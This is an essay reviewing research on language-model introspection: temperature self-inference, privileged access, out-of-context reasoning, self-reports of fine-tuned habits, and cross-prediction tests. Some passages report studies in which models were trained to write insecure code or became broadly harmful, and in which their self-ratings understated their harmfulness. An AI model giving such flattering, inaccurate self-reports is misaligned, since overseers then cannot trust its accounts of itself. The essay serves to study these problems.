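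Even this standard excludes many self-reports. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini can't do. Other steps, such as thinking about an elephant's main characteristics, could loosely correspond to something in its activations. But Comșa and Shanahan reject the whole description, because imitation of human writers explains it better than any causal link to how Gemini produced the poem.

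Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If they read it and correctly say that they have a fever, an internal state has caused an accurate report, but nobody would call this introspection. Song and colleagues require the model's way of finding out about itself to be more reliable than any method an outsider with no inside knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is practical, since there is no benefit in asking the model if an outsider can do just as well with the same computation.

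The condition about effort matters for habits. An outsider can learn that the retailer's model picks the cheaper product by running it on a few hundred pairs and counting its choices. If the model can reliably state the habit in one sentence, it may have privileged access simply because asking it takes so much less work, even though the outsider would eventually learn the same thing.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having "strict privileged access" to a quantity when the model can access it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the input and output texts can't reliably recover it. Suppose a simple classifier can tell from a model's activations whether the model represents a sentence as positive. The model could still have strict privileged access to this, because the observer in the definition sees only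 text. Song and colleagues' definition would not count this as privileged access if the classifier were as reliable as the model and took no more computation to run.

### A model that infers its own temperature

The dispute between Comșa and Shanahan and their critics is mainly about *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next word, and the program that runs it turns the scores into probabilities:

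pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. If only two words are possible, with scores of 2 and 0, the program picks the first word 98% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 79% of the time at 1.5. Users can choose T afresh for each conversation, so the model can't know it from training, and T plays no part in computing the scores.

When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it didn't have one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW" because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes and "quivering scents", described the imagery as unconventional, and answered "HIGH".

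Comșa and Shanahan count these answers as introspection because the temperature influenced the sentence and the sentence influenced the answer. They chose the examples to clarify the concept and didn't measure how often Gemini was right. They also worried that any other model could take over the conversation and answer as if it had written the sentence, so they asked for the sentence and the judgement in a single response. This doesn't solve the problem, because a researcher can give another model a half-finished response as easily as a finished one.

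Song and colleagues tested the procedure on four newer models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They varied the subject (elephants, unicorns, or murlocs, creatures from a video game) and asked for a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one, or just a sentence. Whatever the real temperature, all four models nearly always answered "HIGH" after a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one. The models evidently based their answers on how creative the sentence was, which depended largely on the prompt.

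In a second study, the models judged whether sentences written by themselves or the other models had been generated at a low temperature (0.5 or less) or a high one (1.5 or more). Each judge saw the sentence and the kind of sentence the writer had been asked to produce. Models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and none of the judgements were more accurate than chance.

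This is good evidence that these four models had no special access to their temperature, since with it they should have done better than chance. Aoki and colleagues say in their summary of the study that another model can infer the temperature from the text, but the result doesn't show this, because the other models also performed at chance.

A model could in principle have an advantage over outsiders here. As it rereads its sentence, it can compute how likely it would have been to choose each word, and a run of unlikely words would suggest a high temperature. This would be harder for another model because its probabilities are different. Nothing in the results suggests that the models did this.

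If a model did reliably infer its temperature from the style of its sentence, this would count as introspection under the lightweight definition but not under Song and colleagues' definition, because an outsider could read the same sentence and reach the same conclusion.

It is less clear whether M1's correct answer counts as introspection under Binder and colleagues' two clauses, which require M2 to receive "the same query". If the query is only the instruction to write a sentence and judge it, M2 writes its own sentence and learns nothing about M1's temperature, so M1's answer counts. If M2 also receives M1's sentence, it can match M1, so M1's answer doesn't count. The second reading fits the purpose of the definition better. Binder and colleagues' own experiments avoid the problem because the model must answer without writing out any reasoning first.

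### Representing a state as a state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires both privileged access and a report that comes from a second-order representation. This is an internal state that represents another internal state and not just the input. A model that infers its temperature from its own sentence fails their first condition, privileged access, because the evidence is in the text.

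A report produced by self-simulation can meet the first condition and fail the second. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked whether it would answer a question with an even number might internally compute its answer and then check whether that answer is even. An outsider can't do this without running the model. But Singh and colleagues point out that the model only has to represent the number, not the fact that the number is its own answer. The procedure is close to transparency, since the model finds out what it would say by considering the question itself.

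Introspection requires more than taking the model's activations as input, because every layer does that. A model uses its own activations to label a film review as positive, for example, and nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues compare the extra requirement to *reflection* in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. If a shopping program subtracts £18 from £31, a reflective version could also report that it is holding two prices and comparing them.

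They also give a counterexample to the idea that accurate reports show second-order representation. Imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold:

if ‖h‖ > c, print "my activations were altered"

where h is the list of activations and c is the threshold. If tampering usually makes the activations larger, this rule will detect it reliably, and the activations really do cause the report. Yet the rule doesn't represent the activations as altered, any more than a metal strip that bends in the heat has an idea of temperature. The rule passes the lightweight definition easily. It might fail Song and colleagues' definition, since an outsider who can read the activations can measure their size at almost no cost.

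Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes anything a representation. They suggest three kinds of evidence. First, a state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Second, other parts of the model should use the state as information about the model's processing, for example to make an answer more cautious. Third, the state should be separable from its usual cue, large activations. Researchers can check this using large activations that nobody has tampered with, and tampering that leaves the size of the activations unchanged.

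Lindsey similarly requires the model to register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, so that the fact doesn't first appear in the report. Researchers disagree about whether current models meet this requirement. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) argues that its findings support a "functional metacognitive interpretation", because the model processes information about its internal state and regulates whether to express it before answering. A threshold rule with a second rule to suppress its output might also fit that description. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) lists the lack of metacognitive representation among its limitations and suggests harder tasks, such as training a model to compare the importance of two internal features.

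Someone who only wants to know whether a model has been tampered with may not care how it produces a correct warning, but the mechanism affects whether its warnings stay correct when the situation changes. The threshold rule would miss any tampering that left the size of the activations the same, and it would give false alarms if an unusual prompt made them large. The mechanism also matters for Christiano's fourth premise, that a method which elicits knowledge of the world will elicit self-knowledge too. General honesty training might help a model report whatever it represents about itself. But if the model has only a rule that triggers one fixed sentence, the same training wouldn't help it describe its other internal states.

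## How does a model come to know about itself?

Christiano's first premise is that a model's knowledge of itself comes from transfer on the training loss, plus computation. On the narrow reading, models learn about themselves as a by-product of learning to do something else. For most of training, self-knowledge hardly helps a model reduce its loss, which makes this reading harder to believe.

### What the loss rewards

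In the first stage of training, the loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. In a sentence about the French capital, a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Knowing geography therefore directly lowers the loss, but a model's knowledge of itself almost never does, because someone else wrote the text.

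Some exceptions in the training text are conversations with chatbots and articles about them, which a model predicts better if it knows how such systems behave. But this text mostly involves earlier systems, since it has to exist before training starts.

The loss is also lower when a model's predictions reflect its own ignorance. If a model can't tell which of two dates is right, giving each a probability of 0.5 results in a loss of 0.7. Giving one of them 0.99 results in a loss of almost zero half the time and 4.6 the other half, or 2.3 on average. Training therefore pushes the model to account for the limits of its knowledge in its predictions, but not to say "I don't know the date", because the next line in an encyclopaedia is very unlikely to contain those words.

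In later training, developers typically start by fine-tuning a model on example answers. The model is still predicting someone else's text, though now in the voice of an assistant. Developers then often let the model write its own answers and reward the good ones, so its own habits affect its score. For example, a model that often makes mistakes in long multiplication and has access to a calculator will earn more reward if it behaves as if it knew this weakness and uses the calculator for large numbers. Similarly, a model that plans a long piece of work will earn more reward if it avoids plans that it would carry out badly.

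Even here, the model only has to use the calculator to get the reward, and it can do that without being able to say that it is bad at multiplication. Based on incentives alone, we would therefore expect models to act on many facts about themselves but be able to state few of them.

### Text, reward or by-product

A model that correctly calls itself cautious may have learned to do so from text about AI models, from being rewarded for saying it, or as a by-product of becoming cautious. Only the last of these would support the narrow reading of Christiano's premise.

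Text about AI models can teach a model what AI systems are generally like, and this seems to account for much of what models say about themselves. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models the exact questions from a behavioural test, the models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated at 0.24 with what they did, while their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28. The one consistent difference between the two sets of predictions was that the models put their own rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

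Developers can also reward a self-description directly, as they do when they teach a model its name or train adapters to describe a model's behaviour. Rewarding a model for saying "I am cautious" will make it say so whether or not it is cautious, so the description is only as accurate as what the developers know about the model.

To test whether self-knowledge can arise as a by-product, researchers have to exclude the other two sources. They train a model to have a new habit that no existing text describes, using examples that never describe it, and then ask the model about the habit in a new conversation. They borrowed this design from experiments on facts about the world.

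### A city known only by its distances

*Out-of-context reasoning* is when a model states a fact that was only implied across many training examples, with none of those examples in the prompt. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on questions and answers about places with code names. In one example, the question is how far City 50337 is from Sydney, and the answer is 16,900 km. City 50337 is Paris, but none of the examples identify it. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and they added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

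They did this for five cities, with about 5,000 examples for each. When asked in a new conversation which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The models could also use the answer when asked about typical food in the unnamed city, giving the right dish an average probability of 57% when the wrong options were dishes from neighbouring countries.

The models seem to have identified the cities during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead gave a model up to 200 of the examples in the prompt, without letting it write out any reasoning, it essentially failed. So the fine-tuned models probably weren't recalling individual distances and working out the city when asked.

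A plausible explanation is that linking "City 50337" to Paris is an efficient way to reduce the loss. The model has already learned roughly where Paris is, so this one link improves thousands of distance predictions. Through transfer in Christiano's sense, the link also connects the code name to everything else the model has learned about Paris, including the food, although the loss never rewarded that.

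The ability was unreliable on harder problems. In one, the examples mixed the outputs of two arithmetic rules, such as x − 1 and 3x, without naming either rule. The fine-tuned models produced the right mixture of numbers almost perfectly, but when they had to pick the two rules from a list, they did poorly, though better than chance. This task is closer to learning about one's own habit than the city task is, because there is no code name to attach the fact to, and a question about which rules the model has been using is partly a question about the model.

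### Gambles, insecure code and a word game

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on choices that consistently favoured the riskier option, or on programs with security flaws, and then asked the models to describe themselves. The models could often name the behaviour they had been trained on, although the examples did not label it.

Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of these experiments on open models. In the first, the model learned to gamble, typically by choosing a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. They then put questions to the models such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?", usually asking for a one-word answer or a number. With a rank-1 adapter in a single layer, 100% of the answers about risk and 85% of the answers about code described the model correctly.

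In the third experiment, the model played a game in which it had to get another player to say a certain word without saying the word first. When the model was asked afterwards which word it wanted the user to say, its answers fitted "ring" 66% of the time and "spring" 56% of the time. Larger adapters in every layer raised these figures to 72% and 68%, but made little difference to the answers about risk and code.

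Bozoukov and colleagues don't give scores for the same models before fine-tuning, which makes the percentages harder to judge, but another of their tests provides a rough substitute. They took the change that fine-tuning on insecure code had made to a model's activations, added it to a model, and asked that model about risk. Only about 10% of its answers described it as risk-seeking. The corresponding figure for questions about code was around 20%. So most of the self-description seems to come from training on the relevant habit.

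The city and gamble cases are the closest available match between knowledge of the world and knowledge of oneself. In both, gradient descent trains the model on narrow examples that are all consistent with a fact none of them states, and the model later states that fact without any examples in its prompt.

The match isn't perfect, so the scores of 56% and 100% don't show that habits are easier to report than cities. The city question has thousands of possible answers, while the risk question has two. Also, every example about Paris contains the code name that appears in the question, which gives the model something to attach the answer to. The lottery examples contain no such cue, except perhaps that somebody is asking the model to choose.

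### A push that changes both choices and descriptions

Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing both kinds of fact on one model, Gemma 3 12B, with the same type of adapter. They propose the same explanation for both. The model already has a representation of the relevant concept, such as risk, which other parts of the model use. Fine-tuning adds a *steering vector*, a constant push towards that concept. A push towards risk makes the risky lottery more attractive and "risk" a likelier answer to a question about the model's preferences.

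To check this, they extracted the main direction of the push from an adapter and added only that direction to the original model. Much of the effect survived, although it was weaker and less consistent on the arithmetic tasks. Steering vectors they trained from scratch worked about as well as adapters. Bozoukov and colleagues found the same for insecure code and the word game, where a single vector recovered nearly all of the self-description.

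With adapters in every layer, the model described its attitude to risk well but almost never identified the hidden city or the arithmetic rule. If knowledge of the world were easier to put into words than self-knowledge, we would expect the opposite. The model needed an adapter in a single suitable layer to describe the rule 3x + 2, and even then it was only partly successful at naming Tokyo.

Wang and colleagues also trained the model to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned this almost perfectly, but when they asked whether its behaviour depended on a trigger, it did worse than the original model. So although the model followed both habits, it could report only the one that applied everywhere. Betley and colleagues had more success with triggers, so this failure may be specific to the model or the training.

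If the steering-vector explanation is right, it is debatable how far the reports are about the model. The vector causes both the risky choices and the word "risk", so the match between them is no coincidence. But the model need not represent the choices as its own for this to happen. The same vector might also make it describe a stranger as fond of risk. Researchers should test this before concluding that the model has learned something about itself.

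The shared push also suggests that a self-description and a behaviour could stop matching if later training changed them by different amounts. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) found signs of this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, which is known to make models harmful in ways unrelated to trivia. They then fine-tuned the same models on the correct answers. At each stage they scored the harmfulness of the models' behaviour from 0 to 1 and had the models rate themselves on contrasts such as good and evil.

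Harmfulness averaged 0.07 before fine-tuning, rose to 0.71 after the wrong answers and fell to 0.43 after the right ones. The self-ratings started near zero, rose to 0.62 and fell back to 0.14. Vaugrante and colleagues also ran the experiment with insecure code, and across all 15 models the self-ratings closely matched the behaviour in rank order, with a correlation of 0.79. But after the corrective training, the self-ratings of the two smaller sizes fell further than their behaviour improved. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, since the behaviour score counts only the worst of ten answers to each question. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how much the corrective training had improved these models.

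### Preferences that nobody could guess

"Risky" and "harmful" are ordinary concepts that a model can move towards as a whole. A harder test is reporting something arbitrary and precise, such as the random weights between −100 and +100 that Plunkett and colleagues gave Macbeth and their other imaginary shoppers. With 100 shoppers and five weights each, the model had to learn 500 numbers, and a single constant push towards one concept couldn't supply them.

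Each of the 5,000 training examples showed only which of two options a shopper chose. After training, the researchers used thousands of new choices to work out which weights the models were using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers asked the models to report their weights without stating a choice first, so the models couldn't infer the weights from their own choices. GPT-4o mini did about as well as GPT-4o, with a correlation of 0.50 between the weights it reported and the weights it used. Before fine-tuning, its reports had a correlation of −0.01 with those same weights.

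The reports can't have come from text about AI models, because no text describes how Macbeth weighs ceiling height. They also can't have come from a reward for correct descriptions, because the models hadn't yet seen any. They must be a by-product of learning to choose. But the correlation was only about 0.5 for the reports, compared with 0.84 for the choices, so the models could act on the weights much better than they could state them.

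It also isn't clear how the by-product arises, but Plunkett and colleagues mention two possibilities. The model's reports may draw on whatever guides its choices, or fine-tuning on choices may separately train the model to give the matching numbers. In the second case, the reports would be accurate without introspection, and they could become inaccurate if something changed only the choices.

### When the reports lag behind

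Atkinson and Bau joined Plunkett to examine how such reports develop during training. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same kind of task on open models, whose internals they could inspect. Each imaginary character, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine, gives every option x a score:

U(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ · (xᵢ − aᵢᵐⁱⁿ) / (aᵢᵐᵃˣ − aᵢᵐⁱⁿ)

xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, such as its noise level, and aᵢᵐⁱⁿ and aᵢᵐᵃˣ are the lowest and highest values that attribute can take. The fraction scales each attribute to between 0 and 1, pᵢ is the character's random weight on attribute i, and the sum runs over five attributes. The character always chooses the option with the higher score.

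The retailer's model from the earlier example follows a simple case of this rule, with a weight of −100 on price and 0 on everything else. If kettles cost between £10 and £50, the £18 kettle scores −100 × 8/40 = −20 and the £31 kettle scores −100 × 21/40 = −52.5, so the model picks the cheaper one.

Each character has three lists of weights: the intended ones (p), the ones the model's choices imply (p̂) and the ones the model reports (p̃). Atkinson and colleagues call the correlation between p̂ and p *decision performance*, and the correlation between p̂ and p̃ *faithfulness*. A model that had learned the wrong weights could still be perfectly faithful if it reported the weights it was using.

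They trained five sizes of Qwen3 on the choices of 100 characters. Before this training, all but the smallest were more faithful than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. Training on random preferences then made the reports match the choices less well. By the end, all five chose well, with a decision performance of about 0.9, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, had started to regain its original faithfulness.

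Atkinson and colleagues then tuned the training of the 32-billion-parameter model and followed it more closely. Between steps 1,000 and 3,000, its decision performance rose from 0.82 to 0.92, while its faithfulness rose from 0.25 to 0.83. They used the same kind of example throughout and never trained the model to report anything. Its reports became largely faithful only long after it had mostly learned to choose.

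Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 training configurations and picked the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness. Their result shows that accurate reports can emerge without any training to report, but we shouldn't treat this run as typical, because they selected it partly for faithfulness.

Their experiments with Gemma 4, another family of models, also suggest that the delay isn't universal. They again tried 15 configurations, across a small model and one with 31 billion parameters. In some runs of the larger model, choices and reports improved together. In the other runs that produced good choices, faithfulness stayed at 0.3 or below. The small model never combined good choices with accurate reports.

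The delay may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. The Qwen3 results come from a mode in which the model answers immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints write out their reasoning first, the early collapse in faithfulness disappeared. Perhaps the model could recover its preferences by working through a few choices in its reasoning. Or reasoning may have pulled both the choices and the reports back towards common sense, so that they agreed without the model reporting anything it had learned. The published results come from a single run and don't show which explanation is right.

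### Reports that point the wrong way

The Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up with clearly negative faithfulness, meaning they tended to report the opposite of what they did. If one had learned to prefer quiet washing machines, it was more likely to claim it preferred noisy ones. This is stranger than ignorance, which would give a correlation near zero.

A report that is reliably wrong still carries information, because anyone who knew that the correlation was negative could reverse the signs and learn something true about the model's preferences. So the preferences must have affected the reports, and the model went wrong in turning them into numbers. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why, but they speculate that these models store preferences only in their later layers, in a form that distorts the report.

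### Why it might matter where a preference is stored

The idea about layers comes from comparing the unfaithful and faithful checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model. The model has 64 layers, each with its own part of the adapter. Atkinson and colleagues gradually switched these parts off, starting from either end, to see when the choices and reports stopped matching the intended weights. This happened five or six layers earlier in the faithful checkpoint, which suggests that the preferences had moved towards the front of the model.

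One hypothesis is that a model can report a preference only if the preference is stored in an early enough layer for the model's existing mechanism for verbal reports to use it. A forward pass runs through the layers in order, so if the layers that turn a judgement into words come before the layers that hold the preference, the preference can still affect the choice between A and B but not the description.

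They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which couldn't report its preferences when they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, its reports became much more faithful. To check whether this was only because they were training fewer parameters, they then trained only the later layers, and faithfulness was about zero or negative. This is good evidence that the position of the trained layers matters, at least for this model. It doesn't explain why ordinary training moves preferences into earlier layers in some runs and leaves them in later layers in others.

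Wang and colleagues had found a similar effect with facts about the world. A model with adapters in every layer couldn't report the arithmetic rule, but a model with an adapter in a single early or middle layer could. They attribute the advantage of a single layer to less overfitting, and nobody has shown that the two effects have the same cause. If the cause is the same, the obstacle for Gregor Samsa's washing machine isn't peculiar to self-knowledge, because an arithmetic rule stored in the wrong place would be just as hard to state.

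### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

Plunkett and colleagues had warned that an accurate report could still be a coincidence of training. Atkinson and colleagues therefore call a report faithful if it matches the behaviour, and *grounded* if it arises from the same internal process as the behaviour. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both faithful and grounded.

To look for grounding, they trained small adapters, each on one new character, on top of either the unfaithful or the faithful checkpoint. After discarding cases without a clear contrast, they had 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had learned the same character from the same data and chose equally well, but only one reported its preferences accurately.

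They then measured which parts of each small adapter mattered for choosing and which mattered for reporting. The method, *attribution patching*, turns the adapter up from zero to full strength in small steps and estimates how much each part contributes to the change in the model's answer. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 in the faithful adapters and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones, where 1 means the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 means the patterns are unrelated. Reporting relied most on layer 38 in both groups, while choosing relied most on layer 38 in the faithful adapters and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

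These scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened on the adapters directly. They ranked the parts of an adapter by their importance for one task, switched on only the most important, and tested the adapter on the other task. The unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of their normal effect.

The method could be useful where nobody can check a report against behaviour, because it doesn't require anyone to read the report. However, it separates groups better than individuals, since scores varied widely among the faithful adapters and some were as low as those of the unfaithful ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives accurate reports through a process unconnected to its choices. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether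 a report is accurate.

The comparison is also confounded, because all the faithful adapters sat on one checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on another. The 32 pairs therefore compare only two models, and any other difference between the checkpoints could have contributed to the gap. A supplementary analysis avoids this by comparing 100 characters within the unfaithful checkpoint, which reported some characters much better than others. Similarity and faithfulness were still correlated there, but only at 0.2, barely distinguishable from zero. The authors also point out that they studied adapters and simple linear preferences, and that more complicated motives may leave no such signature.

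### A cook that avoids garlic

A learned prohibition is a simpler example of a habit that a model has but never reports. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned from recipes in which a program had replaced the banned ingredients. Another wrote its own recipes and received a higher reward the more of the five it left out. Neither version saw the rule stated.

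The share of dishes for which the model avoided all five ingredients rose from 4% to about 90%, whether it learned from examples or from rewards. But when Agarwal asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid, it named an average of only 0.16 of the five ingredients after learning from examples and 0.07 after learning from rewards. Agarwal had expected the model to remain better able to report what it avoids after learning from rewards, since it has to discover for itself what earns them. The result is a small reason not to assume that training a model on its own answers will produce self-knowledge it can state.

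Before fine-tuning, the model had named 0.48 of the five, and Agarwal interprets the drop as a loss of reporting ability. That seems doubtful, because the untrained model had no ban to report and used the ingredients freely. Its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The low scores after training are better evidence that fine-tuning failed to teach the model to report the ban than that it destroyed an existing ability.

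The model could still describe what it would do in a particular case. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use for a dish, its answers matched its later recipes for 87.8% of the ingredients. Guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient overall would have scored 77.4%. But listing the ingredients for a curry is close to writing the recipe, and the model could do this one dish at a time without forming the general rule. Similarly, the retailer's model might correctly say it would buy the £18 kettle but be unable to say that it always buys the cheaper product.

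The training may also have taught the model to avoid naming the banned ingredients whoever is cooking, not just to leave them out of its own cooking. When Agarwal asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional version of the dish, the share of answers with at least one banned ingredient fell from 93% to 36% after training on examples, and to 14% after training with rewards. Avoiding the words would also stop the model from reporting the ban, because it can't say "I don't use garlic" without saying "garlic". So the failure may reveal more about this kind of training than about self-knowledge in general. A model trained to pick cheaper products wouldn't have this problem, since nothing in the retailer's examples penalises the word "cheaper".

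### How well the first premise holds up

Christiano's first premise is right that models can learn to describe a habit without being told about it or rewarded for describing it. The experiments with random weights are the strongest evidence, because neither common sense nor text about AI can explain their results. This rules out the simplest difference in origin between self-knowledge and knowledge of the world.

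The premise is less secure as a general account of where a model's self-knowledge comes from. In all these experiments, researchers fine-tuned a finished model on hundreds or thousands of examples of one narrow behaviour. A model acquires most of its dispositions differently, during a long training in which many tendencies develop together. Blandfort and Pawar's weak correlations were for these ordinary dispositions. Plunkett and colleagues got better results for ordinary preferences. When GPT-4o chose on behalf of characters that it hadn't seen in fine-tuning, its reported weights correlated at 0.46 with the ones it used. But GPT-4o could have relied on common sense for both the choices and the reports, and the researchers couldn't rule that out because they hadn't assigned random weights in this test.

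The experiments count more strongly against the third premise, that bodies of knowledge with the same origin don't differ in any way that matters for getting the model to state them. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model had learned preferences that it could act on but barely report. The loss and the type of example were the same as at step 3,000. Smaller models never got past that stage. A common origin evidently doesn't guarantee that knowledge will be in a form the model can put into words.

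Yet this isn't evidence that a model has special difficulty stating facts about itself. Wang and colleagues' model described its taste for risk more easily than it named a hidden city, and it failed on the arithmetic rule under the same training. Whether a model can state what it has learned seems to depend on whether it already has a suitable concept, whether the fact always holds or holds only under some condition, and perhaps which layers store it. These factors vary among facts about the world as well as facts about the model.

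The failure is harder to notice, though, when the model describes itself than when it describes the world. A trainer can see at once that "Berlin" is the wrong name for City 50337, but can only tell that a self-description is false by comparing it with the model's choices. A test of the choices alone would have found little wrong with the model at step 1,000.

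## Does a model know its own behaviour better than an outsider does?

One alternative to asking a model how it will behave is to give a second model a record of the first model's past behaviour and ask the second for predictions. If the second model predicts the first model's behaviour as well as the first model does, the first has no privileged access to its own behaviour, however accurate its self-descriptions are.

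### The cross-prediction test

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model, M1, has an advantage in predicting itself. They run it on thousands of prompts and record its answers. They then fine-tune M1 to answer questions about those answers, and fine-tune a different model, M2, on the same questions with the same correct responses. Finally, both models predict what M1 will do with new prompts. M1's advantage is

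(accuracy of M1 predicting M1) − (accuracy of M2 predicting M1)

and it should be close to zero if both models rely only on the record.

Binder and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. The prompts called for short answers, such as the next animal after "sheep, lion, cow" or a choice about whether a company should raise its prices. The models had to predict a property of the answer, for example its second letter or whether it was the more wealth-seeking option. They had to reply without writing out their reasoning, because otherwise a model would name the animal and then read off the letter. The researchers trained each model on about 30,000 examples from six sets of prompts and tested it on six others.

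Before this training, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 32.6% of the time, only slightly better than always guessing its most common answer. Training raised its accuracy to 49.4%, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

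Testing in both directions controls for general ability. If GPT-4o had won the first comparison only because it was the better predictor, it should have won the second too. The researchers also checked whether M2 had too little training data, and found that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The training questions addressed M2 as "you" although the answers came from M1, but changing "you" to "another model" made almost no difference.

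M1 also predicted probabilities better. If a model would answer "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict a 70% chance that the second letter is "a". The training examples showed only each model's most likely answer, with no direct information about the alternatives. Yet on the animal task, training Llama to predict itself reduced its average error from 23.0 to 8.7, where 0 is perfect. Cross-prediction training reduced the error only to 21.3. Llama improved less on other properties.

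The test does not control for how similar the two models are. M1 starts with its own habits, while M2 starts with different ones and has to learn M1's from examples. A near-copy of M1 might predict M1 as well as M1 does, and nobody would say the copy was introspecting. The test also doesn't show how M1 arrives at its predictions.

### Changing the behaviour without updating the predictions

M1 might have predicted itself from memorised facts about its behaviour. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how the model answered new prompts, though none of the new examples asked it for a prediction.

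On prompts where the model's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. GPT-4 gave similar results and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. A memorised self-description would have gone out of date, so the model's predictions must depend at least partly on whatever produces its answers.

This experiment had no M2, but the model before the change would have been a very good one. Researchers could fine-tune the unchanged model on the changed model's answers and see whether it predicts them as well as the changed model does. The two models would be much more alike than GPT-4o and Llama, so any advantage the changed model still had would be harder to attribute to similarity.

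### Where the advantage disappears

Binder and colleagues had much less success with longer answers. Models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a response any better than by guessing the most common outcome. They also trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?" would sway Llama's answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o scored 76.5% at the same task. The training did not consistently help on other tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks where copies of a model had to coordinate with each other.

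Results for ordinary dispositions are similar. Blandfort and Pawar gave twelve models a record of their own measured behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in further tests. The predictions correlated with the models' actual behaviour at 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated at 0.28. Claude may have been better at reading such records than some of the twelve, but the models also predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

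### The self-simulation objection

When Binder and colleagues first published their results, a critic offered a simpler explanation. Suppose someone asks a model for the third letter of the country it would name after "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The fine-tuned model may ignore the hypothetical wording, work out that the next country is Honduras, and answer with its third letter, "n". Models can already combine two steps without writing out the intermediate answer, for example when they name the mother of the 42nd US president without first naming Bill Clinton. If the critic is right, M1 predicts its own answers better than M2 does only because M1 is more likely to continue the list as M1 would.

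Binder and colleagues accept that something like this may be happening, and had proposed it themselves under the name *self-simulation*. They reply that M1 still learns something M2 can't. Any capable model can work out who the president's mother was from facts in the training text, but that text doesn't determine that this particular model would say "Honduras". They also argue that a model or a person can learn something worth knowing through simulation. People who imagine standing at a lever that would divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save five, may learn something about their own values.

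The two sides mostly agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether it counts as introspection. If they are right about the mechanism, it limits what a model can find out. A one-word answer takes one or a few forward passes, so the model may be able to compute the word and one of its properties while processing the question. A film review takes hundreds, and the model can't fit them all into the one that predicts the review's tone. Someone who hates violent films knows that their review of a slasher film would be negative without composing it, because they know a general fact about their own taste. The critic wanted evidence of this sort of knowledge, which the models seemed to lack when they failed to predict the tone of their own reviews.

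### Does a model know what it knows?

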